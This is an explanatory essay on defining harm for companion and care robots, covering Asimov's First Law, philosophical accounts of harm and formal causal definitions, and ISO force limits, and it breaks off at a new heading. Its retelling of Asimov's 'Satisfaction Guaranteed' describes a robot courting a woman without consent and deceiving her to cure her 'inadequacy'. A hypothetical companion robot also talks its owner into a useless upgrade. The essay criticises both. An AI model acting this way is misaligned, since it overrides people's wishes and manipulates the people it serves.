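# Defining harm to humans for social and companion robots: harm, consent and inaction

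## What does the rule against harming humans say, and why do companion and care robots strain it?

The First Law of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his science fiction, forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. It takes precedence over two other laws, one about obedience and one about self-protection. Engineers and philosophers have since used it as a starting point for thinking about what machines may do to people. The rule looks simplest when a robot works behind a fence and the only danger is that its arm will hit someone. It is harder to apply to robots that nurse, befriend or have sex with people, because a person may want something that looks like an injury, or may refuse help that would keep them safe.

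### The wording and the ranking

Asimov's three laws of robotics first appeared together in "Runaround", a story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942 and reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). The First Law is that "a robot may not injure a human being, or, through inaction ..." The Second Law requires a robot to obey orders from people "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

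Asimov traced the laws to a conversation with his editor, John W. Campbell, in December 1940. Campbell said Asimov already had them in his head and only needed to state them. Asimov said he added the inaction clause, the half of the First Law that requires robots to try to prevent harm to humans, because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by the Victorian writer Arthur Hugh Clough. The poem advises the reader not to kill but adds that one need not strive "officiously to keep alive".

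The ban on injuring covers only what a robot does, while the inaction clause covers any harm a robot could prevent, whatever the cause. The rule does not mention consent. Asimov defined neither "injure" nor "harm", and he used both in the same sentence without indicating whether he meant different things by them. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in *Would 'Deviant' Sex Robots Violate Asimov's Law of Robotics?*, treats them as near synonyms. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis for computing professionals, found both words hard to define. The boundary between mortal danger and lesser injury is unclear, and a robot with any understanding of human feelings would also have to count psychological harm.

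"Runaround" is mostly about the ranking of the laws. Powell explains that each law sets up a "potential" of a certain strength in the robot's brain, and the stronger potential wins. The robot Speedy has gone to fetch selenium, which Powell and his colleague Donovan need to survive the heat. Donovan gave the order as a matter of routine, so the Second Law's potential is weak. The Third Law's potential is stronger than usual because Speedy's model is very expensive and its makers wanted to protect it. There is danger near the selenium pool, so Speedy circles it at the distance where the two potentials balance. According to a Penguin Random House teachers' guide, Powell breaks the deadlock by using the First Law. He deliberately walks too far from safety to get back alone, and Speedy comes to save him.

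The ranking of the laws also determines whether a robot may grant a request. Someone who asks a robot to pierce her ear is giving it an order, which comes under the Second Law. If piercing an ear is an injury, the order conflicts with the First Law and the robot has to refuse. Clarke concluded that in more serious cases, too, the First Law stops people from using a robot as an accomplice, whether in murder and battery or in self-mutilation and suicide, where the person giving the order may be the one who gets hurt. "Leave me alone" is also an order, and the inaction clause overrides it whenever obeying would let the person come to harm.

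So what a person wants can matter only by changing whether something counts as an injury or a harm. The debate about sex robots that spank or whip people on request centers on whether consent can do that, which the text of the law doesn't settle.

### "Satisfaction Guaranteed"

Asimov himself showed how broadly "harm" can be interpreted in "Satisfaction Guaranteed", a story published in *Amazing Stories* in April 1951 and later reprinted in *The Rest of the Robots*. U.S. Robots wants to put robots into ordinary households and needs to test one in a real home. Larry Belmont, an employee who wants a promotion, offers his own. His wife Claire protests that she can't have the machine in the house, but Larry pushes her into the living room with a hand on her back and soon leaves for Washington. The robot, TN-3 or "Tony", looks like a handsome man and will stay for three weeks. Susan Calvin, the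 company's robot psychologist, reassures Claire by reciting the First Law.

Tony cooks and cleans. Then Claire blurts out that her husband thinks she has no brain, and that she will never be the hostess he needs, someone like the elegant Gladys Claffern. Tony reads library books on decorating, fashion and cosmetics. He cuts Claire's hair, changes her make-up and redoes the house, and when Gladys snubs her in a shop, he proposes a party. Claire is by turns grateful and appalled. After he presses her hands, she runs to scrub them. She screams when he catches her falling from a ladder, and from then on she sleeps with a chair against the bedroom door. On the last evening, just before the guests arrive, Tony takes her in his arms, tells her he does not want to leave, and bends to kiss her. He has opened the curtains, so the guests see them and envy her. She enjoys this for a few hours, then remembers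 that he is a robot and weeps all night.

Calvin explains afterwards that Tony was obeying the First Law. He could not allow harm, "and harm was coming to Claire Belmont through her own sense of inadequacy". He courted her to remedy this, and the remedy depended on other people seeing it. Her colleague Peter Bogert replies that the effect was horrifying even if the courtship was a pretence. Claire avoided the robot, screamed when he held her and spent the last night in hysterics. Calvin agrees that the company must rebuild the model, but her reason is that women can fall in love with a machine that can't fall in love with them.

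The inaction clause drives the plot. Claire was already ashamed when Tony arrived, and the First Law required him to act on it. Nobody ordered him to court her or asked her about it, though she had already screamed once at his touch. If Calvin is right about his motives, the cure also depended on deceiving her. The two experts have read the same report but disagree about what the harm was. Bogert identifies it as her fright, and Calvin as the hopeless attachment Tony left behind. Larry is delighted with his changed wife, if a little frightened. The First Law gives no way to choose between these verdicts, because each rests on a different idea of harm.

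### Robots in the home in 2026

Tony would now fit several categories. A social robot is one that interacts with people through speech, gesture or touch. A companion robot is a social robot meant to give company, affection or intimacy over a long period, and a sex robot is one kind of companion robot. A care robot helps look after someone who is sick, disabled, old or very young. The categories overlap, since a robot that reminds a widow to take her pills may also be the one she talks to most.

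The companion robots people already live with are modest devices. Some imitate pets, such as Paro, Lovot and Moflin, which are listed in Lider's *Roboti prijatelji osvajaju svijet*, a Croatian survey of the market. ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, looks more like a desk lamp. It starts conversations unprompted and stores what its owner tells it, so that it can ask about a bad back days later. According to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), New York State's Office for the Aging has given free ElliQs to more than 900 older people, and users in the programme interact with the robot 41 times a day on average. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, cites a state figure of a 95% reduction in loneliness, which covers only people who used the robot for at least 30 days.

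ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled care robot that the University of New Hampshire is testing with Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia, and his wife Brenda. The robot prompts Brian to eat lunch and drink water, and asks him for a yes or no before leading him through exercises. If he refused the water, a robot under the First Law would have to treat his refusal as an order, but disobey it as soon as thirst threatened to harm him.

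Humanoids come closer to Asimov's picture, at least in outline. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported in February that the American firm 1X sells NEO, a soft-bodied household robot, for $20,000 or $499 a month. In April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production and planned its first customer shipments for the same year. NEO can do only basic chores alone. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that for other chores, the owner books a session in which an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot remotely. In China, PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots in seven cities on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Realbotix is taking reservations for silicone-skinned humanoids "designed for companionship,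 education, and wellness", with delivery in the second half of 2027.

ABC News judged in May that humanoids were still far from useful in most homes, and noted that one that trips could fall on somebody who can't get out of the way. Such an injury is clearly harm, but harm is harder to define when a robot works as intended.

### The plot-device objection

It is fair to question whether Asimov's laws matter to people who build real robots, because he wrote them to generate stories. He said the laws were just ambiguous enough to create the trouble that stories need, and Clarke reads their inconsistencies as evidence that they were purely a literary device. On this view, it makes little sense to criticize the First Law for leaving harm undefined, since the stories depend on that ambiguity.

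Lin grants that Asimov's laws are mostly a plot device but still takes them seriously. Designers may well instruct medical and care robots to "do no harm", and whoever gives that instruction has to know what harm is, whether or not they use Asimov's laws. Medicine has long faced a similar problem. Surgeons cut people open and physiotherapists bend joints that hurt, but neither thinks of this as breaking the rule against doing harm. They rely on a shared understanding of the rule that its words do not spell out. Clarke also takes the stories seriously because roboticists know the laws so well that the laws shape their work, if only subconsciously. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, attributed his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot*.

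The reply seems right. It shows that a shorter or more respectable rule containing the word "harm" will raise the same questions, though it gives no reason to install the First Law in anything. Clarke suggests avoiding the worst cases by keeping robots out of the operating theatre, and points out that the laws would also limit a robot's usefulness in a nursery, where discipline may look like cruelty. A factory owner can accept such limits, but they rule out much of a care robot's job.

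### Paternalism, omission and wrong

Autonomy is a person's standing to run their own life by their own judgement. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. An article in The Conversation illustrates the conflict between them with an old person who wants to go for a steep walk. Falls are a common hazard after 65, and a person can rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to a life under constant watch. A robot that respects this choice and doesn't intervene breaks the rule's inaction clause. The article's conclusion covers only competent adults and minor injuries, so it leaves out many of the people who most need a care robot.

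An omission is a failure to do something one could have done. Many people think it is worse to push someone off a ladder than to fail to catch them, even if the fall is the same. The First Law forbids both and doesn't treat either as worse. Asimov later wrote about a robot without the inaction clause in "Little Lost Robot", and it became dangerous.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), distinguished hurting, harming and wronging people. Hurting them means causing pain or another unpleasant state, which may leave them no worse off, as with an injection. Harming them, in Feinberg's basic sense, means setting back their interests, the things in which they have a real stake, such as health or savings. Harm need not hurt, and they may never find out about it. Wronging them means violating their rights. A robot that read its owner's letters and did nothing with them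 would wrong her, though it might never harm her. Consent matters most to wronging, because Feinberg held that people who freely agree to a risk or an injury cannot complain that it wronged them, even if it sets back their interests.

Philosophers disagree about how to define a setback, and rival theories of harm give different answers for the same event. But even the rough distinction clarifies part of the dispute over Claire Belmont. Bogert's evidence, the screams and the sleepless night, shows that Tony hurt her. Calvin's worry, that Claire has fallen in love with something that can't love her back, is about harm. Neither mentions that Tony embraced her without asking and, on Calvin's own reading, lied to her about why.

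## What does it mean to harm someone?

Feinberg's idea of harm as a setback to a person's interests leaves open what to measure the setback against. We could compare how the person is now with how she was before the event, or with how she would have been if it had not happened. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a woman slips in her kitchen and a care robot grabs her arm. The grip bruises her, but without it she would have broken her hip. She is worse off than before she slipped but much better off than if the robot had stood still, so whether the robot broke the First Law depends on which comparison we use.

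If a robot grips a woman to stop her from falling and bruises her, the bruise is a pro tanto harm, an effect that is bad for her in one respect, whatever good comes with it. A net harm leaves a person worse off on balance, counting all its good and bad consequences. The grip does no net harm if the only alternative was letting her fall.

Neither notion works as a rule on its own. If the First Law forbids pro tanto harm, the robot breaks it whether it grips the woman or lets her fall, and it can never give anyone an injection. If the law forbids only net harm, the robot may catch her but need not be careful about it, since even a brutal grip would harm her less than breaking her hip.

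### Comparing with what would have happened

Much of the recent debate starts from the counterfactual comparative account, the view that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In Hanna's formulation (*Harm*, 2015), an event harms a person overall if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world is an imagined situation as much like the real one as possible without the event.

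The account is appealing because it explains why poisoning someone's tea is harmful and catching someone who is falling is not, and because it covers losses the victim never feels. Suppose being unhurt is worth 1 to the woman in the kitchen, a bruised arm 0.8 and a broken hip 0.1. The grip bruises her arm but prevents the broken hip. It leaves her 0.7 better off than she would have been, so it does her no net harm.

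The philosopher Ben Bradley nevertheless rejected the account in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). According to de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2017), Bradley thought it the most plausible account available but fatally flawed, because it fails in cases of preemption and omission.

Preemption happens when one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. The heart attack left him no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the counterfactual account implies that it did not harm him, which is hard to believe. The same problem arises in a more realistic case, where a companion robot talks its owner into spending her savings on a useless upgrade on the day a telephone fraudster would have taken them. She would have been just as poor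 without the robot, but nobody would excuse its maker for that reason.

When applied to omissions, the account doesn't distinguish harming someone from merely not benefiting them. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. If a robot combined this account with the First Law, the inaction clause would require it to benefit its owner whenever it could. It could nearly always do so by telling her another joke or making her another cup of tea.

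### Repairs to the comparison

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, also defines harm by comparison, but compares a person's condition after an event with her condition before it. On this view, an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to end up in a worse condition than the one she started in. Batman was alive before the heart attack, so it harmed him. Robin had no golf clubs before Batman decided to keep them, so that decision did not harm Robin. Both verdicts seem right. Zhou offers this as an account of pro tanto harm, and it implies that the robot's grip does harm the woman, who had no bruise a moment earlier.

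Accounts that define harm only as being made worse off than before have difficulty with people who are already badly off. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) imagines that Harry is about to rescue you and a third person stops him. You are no worse off than before, though the third person has plainly done something to you. A care home robot could do the same by parking in a doorway while a nurse is hurrying to a man on the floor. One could answer that the man has lost the prospect of rescue, which he had before. Shiffrin replies that this reintroduces the counterfactual comparison, because the man's loss consists in what would have happened if the robot had stayed out of the way. This is a serious problem for such accounts, since many of the people a care robot looks after are ill or in decline to begin with.

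Daniel Immerman proposed that an agent harms a person by leaving her worse off than if the agent had done nothing to her. This correctly implies that a villain harms Batman by spraying tear gas in one of his eyes, even if the villain would otherwise have sprayed both. Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, replied that the proposal fails when an agent does several things at once, as robots usually do. If a robot pinches a man's skin while lifting him out of the bath, he is better off than if it had done nothing to him, but the pinch still harmed him.

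In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2022) propose their own theory, that an event harms someone if it has a negative influence on their well-being. They argue that it avoids the counterexamples to rival theories, and they anticipate the objection that it is circular or too obvious to be informative. The theory may well be true, but someone programming the kitchen robot would still have to decide whether the bruise or the unbroken hip determines the grip's influence on well-being, and that requires a comparison.

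### Harm as a bad state to be in

Two American philosophers, Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin, define harm without asking how the person would otherwise have fared. On Harman's account, people harm someone if they cause him pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. The heart attack counts as harm even though a cannonball was on its way, and so do the bruise and a surgeon's cut. Having no golf clubs doesn't count, because it isn't a bad state of this kind.

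A list of bad states like this one leaves out some harms. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out in *Counterfactual harm* that someone who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot has harmed him, although owning half a jackpot is not a bad state. Shiffrin objects that Harman measures harm against a healthy body, which doesn't capture what is harmful about rape or explain what ill health has in common with other harms. The gap is large for companion robots, because most of the harms they could cause, such as deceiving a person or cutting her off from her friends, don't injure her body.

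Shiffrin's alternative, from a 1999 article on whether people can sue over being born, defines harms as conditions that open a "significant chasm or conflict" between a person's will and her circumstances. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, raises the question of whether anyone could harm herself voluntarily under this definition. The worry is fair, and it also applies when someone asks a robot to hurt her.

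Her argument against comparison starts from the belief that avoiding harm matters more than conferring benefits. This is difficult to explain if harm and benefit are just movements down and up a single scale. The handout gives the example of one person who would have been at 422 on such a scale and ends up at 421, and another who would have been at −5 and ends up at 0. On a comparative account, the first has been harmed and the second has benefited, even though the second is far worse off than the first.

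This leads to Shiffrin's best-known claim, that we may generally inflict a lesser harm on someone without her consent to save her from a greater one, but not to give her a pure benefit, meaning a benefit that doesn't consist in preventing or relieving a harm. You may burn an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to keep his face from burning, but not to make his face extremely handsome. In another of her cases, a rich man can give his money away only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon, and one of them breaks a stranger's arm. The stranger may be glad of the gold on balance and still have a right to compensation for the arm, unlike a drowning person whose rescuer breaks her arm.

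Critics can argue that these verdicts may depend on what the person would have consented to, since almost anyone would agree to a rescue, while people differ about whether a handsome face is worth a burn. Shiffrin replies that the difference remains even when consent is equally likely in both cases. Critics can also keep a single scale of harm and benefit but give losses more weight than gains, as people tend to do with money. On that scale, a big enough benefit would justify a robot hurting someone who hasn't agreed to it. Shiffrin's stronger principle rules this out for any pure benefit, although she also mentions a weaker version that permits it if the benefit is large enough. The weighting approach is easier to program, but it would let a robot improve people against their will whenever its estimate of the improvement is high.

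The kitchen rescue easily passes Shiffrin's test, but Tony's courtship of Claire Belmont is harder to judge. Calvin defended Tony by describing Claire's sense of inadequacy as a harm that was coming to her. If Calvin is right, Tony frightened Claire to prevent something worse. If Claire merely lacked Gladys Claffern's poise, Tony frightened her to confer a benefit, and he needed her consent.

Shiffrin also argues that a justified harm is still a harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life has done nothing wrong, but the patient has still been harmed in a way that calls for pain relief and a prosthesis. By the same reasoning, the kitchen robot should fetch some ice and tell the woman's doctor about the bruise. A robot that considered only net harm would record a success and do neither.

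### Doing without the concept

Bradley concluded from these failures that we should replace the notion of harm, which he called "a Frankensteinian jumble", with more coherent ones. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, reports that Bradley set seven requirements for a theory of harm. One is that it should fit our judgements about cases, which is difficult for all the accounts above. For a robot, Bradley's proposal might mean deleting the word "harm" from its instructions and writing separate rules about pain, broken bones, money and so on.

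Replacing the word "harm" with specific rules has some merit, and engineers already work with limits on force and speed. But the rules would conflict in the kitchen, where a rule against bruising and a rule against letting people fall require opposite actions. Someone would have to rank them and decide which helpful acts the robot may omit. The word is also hard to avoid in law. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) found more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for an AI act. The title of *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) suggests that philosophers still defend the concept too.

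### A causal definition with a default

Beckers and colleagues, a team of two computer scientists and a philosopher of causation, think that much of the difficulty in defining harm comes from a crude idea of causation. They tried to write a formal definition because machines have no informal understanding of harm to rely on.

Their definition starts with a causal model of the situation. The model is a list of variables, such as whether the robot grips and whether the woman hits the floor, with equations that fix how some of them depend on others. Background facts, which they call the context, determine the rest. One variable stands for the outcome as a whole. Each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is, usually from the affected person's point of view. The definition also includes a default utility, the level below which an outcome is bad enough that it may count as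 harm.

The next step is a test for causation. Under the simplest test, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the act. Batman's heart attack fails this test because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Beckers and colleagues use a version of a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows the modeller to change the act while holding other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead when it arrived. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death under this definition.

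An act then harms a person when it meets two conditions, and strictly harms her when it also meets a third:

- H1: the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- H2: there is an alternative act such that doing what the agent did, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: the actual outcome is no better than the outcome the same alternative would really have led to, with nothing held fixed.

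Under H1, Batman doesn't harm Robin in the golf clubs example. Robin had no claim to the clubs, so the default is his not having them, and he is no worse off than that. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would be his getting them, and Batman would have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips and nearly always gets them, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one.

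### The bruised arm, worked through

In the kitchen, the woman has slipped, and the robot either grips her or doesn't. She hits the floor if and only if it doesn't grip her. She breaks her hip (0.1) if she hits the floor, and gets a bruise (0.8) if the robot grips her and she stays off it. If neither happened, she would be unhurt (1). We take 1 as the default because she was unhurt before she slipped.

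The actual outcome is 0.8, which is below 1, so H1 holds. For H2, we hold fixed the fact that she did not hit the floor, and remove the grip. She would then be unhurt, so gripping her rather than not gripping her caused a bruise rather than no injury, and the grip harmed her. For H3, we remove the grip and hold nothing fixed. She would then hit the floor and break her hip, which is much worse than what actually happened, so H3 fails and the grip did not strictly harm her.

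Most people would probably also say that the robot hurt her and was right to do so. The closest example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* is a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle. The crash injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer could admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

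Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have steered clear of both if the car had alerted him. Adding this third option to the model changes the verdict to strict harm. The same happens in the kitchen example if the robot could have caught the woman round the waist and left her unhurt. Compared with that, the actual grip made her worse off even with nothing held fixed, so all three conditions are met and the grip strictly harmed her. The result would be the same if catching her round the waist left a faint mark, an outcome worth 0.95.

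It is less clear when a gentler hold counts as possible. The robot's hand may have been capable of one that its software did not include, or the software may have included it but needed another half second. In the car case, the manufacturer gets the milder verdict by giving the car only two options, and a robot maker could do the same by leaving movements out of the software.

The modeller also has a less obvious choice, whether to include a separate variable for hitting the floor. Without one, there is nothing to hold fixed, so removing the grip always leads to a broken hip. H2 then fails, and under the definition the grip did not harm the woman. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a rescuer, Veronica, breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river. If Veronica could only pull or not pull, they find no harm. They found harm in the similar car case, but the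 river model has no step between the rescue and the outcome. They accept that there is often no unique correct model, so the definition can be used to describe a disagreement about harm more easily than to resolve it.

### Comparing with a default action

Richens and colleagues, whose work prompted Beckers and colleagues to look at harm, stay closer to the counterfactual comparative account. They use a default action instead of a default utility. They calculate harm as the utility the person would have had under the default action minus the utility she actually has, and count a negative result as zero. When the outcome of the default action is uncertain, they average over the possibilities, given what actually happened. They calculate benefit the same way, but with the subtraction reversed.

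If the default is not to grip, the harm in the kitchen is zero and the benefit is 0.7. If the default is the gentler hold, the harm is 0.2. The table lists these results alongside those of the other definition.

| Definition and default | Robot could only grip or do nothing | A gentler hold was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, default utility 1 (unhurt) | Harm, but not strict harm | Strict harm |
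| Beckers and colleagues, default utility 0.1 (broken hip) | No harm | No harm |
| Richens and colleagues, default action: no grip | Harm 0, benefit 0.7 | Harm 0, benefit 0.7 |
| Richens and colleagues, default action: gentler hold | Does not apply | Harm 0.2 |

The method also distinguishes between treatments with the same recovery rate. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but the first drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The second does so in one in ten of all patients. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is therefore 0 for the first drug and 0.1 for the second. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in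 expected utility, which is 0.3 for each drug, so a machine that maximizes expected utility would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues suggest giving harm an extra penalty. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

The two groups have criticized each other's definitions in detail. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who gives the standard medicine and sets off a rare allergic reaction worse than the original illness. If the standard medicine is also the default action, the act is compared with itself and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default doesn't have to be the approved action, and that anyone who wants to know whether the medicine hurt the patient should compare it with no medicine. This meets the objection, but only by relying on the investigator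 to pick the right comparison.

Their best counterexample to the rival definition involves a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to him but stays on the bank. Two enemy marksmen are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we imagine the officer swimming out while holding fixed that the first marksman never fired, the soldier lives. H2 therefore holds, and under this definition the officer harmed him. H3 doesn't rule this out, because the outcome for the soldier is equally bad whether or not the officer swims out. It seems wrong to blame the officer for a death he could not have prevented, and a robot using this definition might count every failed rescue as harm it caused.

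Richens and colleagues handle preemption by counting only an act's direct effects when necessary. If the kitchen robot's maker ignores that the grip kept the woman off the floor, the grip's direct harm is 0.2, even though its total harm is zero. But they don't have a general rule for when to use direct harm and when to use total harm. They compare a thief who steals one dollar from Bob before a second thief can take two with a sniper who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The causal model is the same in both cases, but they judge that the first thief harmed Bob and the sniper did not harm the captive. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which causal path to count gives the modeller too much freedom to get the answer he wants. They are right, although the choice of variables in their own account gives him similar freedom.

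### Answers since 2022

Neither definition has replaced the other. Beckers and colleagues kept H1 to H3 in the 2024 journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They had always conceded that checking the conditions becomes intractable as a model grows, but had expected real models to be small. The journal version adds that a policymaker with many variables can build a simpler, more abstract model and check the conditions there. This is more useful to a regulator assessing a robot's handling policy than to a robot with half a second to act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for proving that AI systems meet safety specifications, adopted the definition with its default utility but left out H3. Under that version, the rough rescue and the needlessly rough rescue both simply count as harm.

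A newer objection concerns comparing options in pairs. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects). Without treatment, one patient in six dies (1) and the others keep the latent infection (4). Strong antibiotics cure half the patients with some side effects (5) and leave the other half with a highly resistant infection (2). Weak antibiotics cure one in six completely (6) and leave the others with a less resistant infection (3). At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A clinic that started with no treatment and switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients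 as it harmed would end up using weak antibiotics, which harm most patients compared with no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't produce a circular ranking. In their example all three averages are 3.5. But averages can't distinguish between the two drugs that Richens and colleagues described, one of which kills people who would have lived. The circular ranking also depends on changing the baseline at every step. With "no treatment" as the baseline throughout, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients and weak ones at least two thirds, and the ranking is stable. A robot maker that tests each new gripping routine only against the previous release could make the same mistake as the clinic.

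Counterfactual harm is also hard to measure. As *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out, it depends on at least one outcome that nobody can observe, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. A trial gives the share of patients who recover in each group, which is usually enough to calculate only a range for the share who were worse off for taking the drug. The woman's hip is easier, since the physics of a fall is fairly predictable. It is much harder to know whether a lonely man would have called his daughter if his companion robot hadn't been there. Researchers still use the idea because an action that is better on average can leave a large share of individuals worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this share the harm rate.

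### What the default decides

Both definitions let whoever applies them choose the default. In the kitchen example, setting the default to 1 means that the woman was entitled to come out of the accident unhurt. Setting it to 0.1 makes the broken hip the baseline, so no grip that leaves her better off than that can harm her, even if the robot could have used a gentler one. The default could also be based on what a competent nurse would have achieved. If nurses who catch a falling patient usually leave the same bruise, the default is 0.8 and the robot has done no harm.

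Which of these is right depends on what the woman may expect of the robot, and that can't be worked out from the numbers. This is circular, because a designer wants a definition of harm to work out what the robot owes people, but she has to decide what it owes them before she can set the default. Shiffrin similarly objected to any account with a threshold, arguing that deciding where to put the threshold reopens the question of what harm is. Beckers and colleagues regard the flexibility of the default as an advantage. A family and a hospital that disagree about whether a missed tumour counts as harm can at least see that they disagree about the default.

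The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts that whether an act counts as harming depends on the alternative that the people talking about it have in mind. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, finds this too strange, because someone could then say that he truthfully called an act a harming yesterday even though it was not one. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, admits that this is strange but doesn't think it refutes his view. In conversation, people can usually cope with a standard that shifts, as they do with words like "tall". A robot can't pick up the standard from conversation so easily, and it may have to act before anyone has spoken.

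A robot's job largely determines the default against which its failure to act is compared. Richens and colleagues contrast a doctor who neglects to give a patient the standard treatment with a passer-by who has no duty to treat him. The doctor's default is to give the treatment and the passer-by's is to do nothing, so on their account only the doctor harms the patient.

Some defaults are still better than others. A default of 0.1 in the kitchen is a poor one because it gives the maker no reason to improve the grip. It also suits the maker best after an accident, and neither definition prevents anyone from choosing it then. If the maker had to state the default and the robot's available movements before selling the robot, buyers could at least find out that "harmless" only meant better than a fall to the kitchen floor.

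## How much pain, fright or distress counts as harm?

Besides a default to compare outcomes with, a robot needs a threshold for how big a difference matters. If the default is being unhurt, as in the kitchen example, a faint mark can count as harm, and so can a tug at a knot when a robot combs a woman's hair. Factory engineers faced this problem when they removed the fences between robots and workers, because they could no longer rule out collisions. They settled on a physical limit close to the point where pressure begins to hurt.

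### Force and pressure limits

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), limits how hard a robot may press or strike each part of a worker's body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that ISO copied these limits unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for installing industrial robots.

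The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers who commissioned the study, explains that each limit is the third quartile of the results. About three quarters of the subjects were already in pain at the limit, so a robot that stays within the limits may still hurt most people slightly.

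The force limits, by contrast, come from the insurers' research institute, which reviewed 180 publications to find the forces at which very slight injuries begin. These injuries are too slight for the lowest grade on the scale that doctors use for accident victims. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* gives swelling and small bruises as examples of the onset of injury. A robot has to respect both the force and pressure limits because they guard against different things. A sharp edge reaches the pressure limit first. A padded arm spreads its force so widely that the skin hardly hurts, but it can still damage deeper tissue or knock someone over.

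Engineers then convert the force limit into a speed limit. The specification models flesh as a spring of stiffness k, which stores energy F²/2k when a force F compresses it. When a robot hits a body part at relative speed v, the energy that compresses the flesh is ½μv². The mass μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part (the mass of each that takes part in the collision) through the formula 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body). Setting the two energies equal, with F at the force limit, gives the highest permitted speed, v = F/√(μk).

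*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the stiffness and mass that the specification assigns to each body region. The table applies these values to a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, such as an arm with 16 kg of moving parts carrying a 2 kg load. ISO estimates effective mass by adding the load to half the mass of the moving parts.

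| Body region | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force limit (N) | Force limit for a brief impact (N) | Highest speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 | 65 | 65 | 0.14 m/s |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 | 0.63 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 | 1.36 m/s |

The limit for the face, 65 newtons, is roughly the weight of a 6.6 kg object. This low limit seldom matters in a factory, because DGUV tells installers to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head. It matters more for a care robot that shaves a man or washes his face, because the robot has to touch his face to do the job.

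The limits would also have prevented the rescue in the kitchen. A robot may grip an upper arm with 150 newtons, or 300 if the contact lasts less than half a second. Holding up half the weight of a 60 kg woman takes about 290 newtons, and she would need support for longer than half a second, so the 150-newton limit would apply. The limits are based only on pro tanto harm, not on what the contact prevents.

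### Frail and very young people

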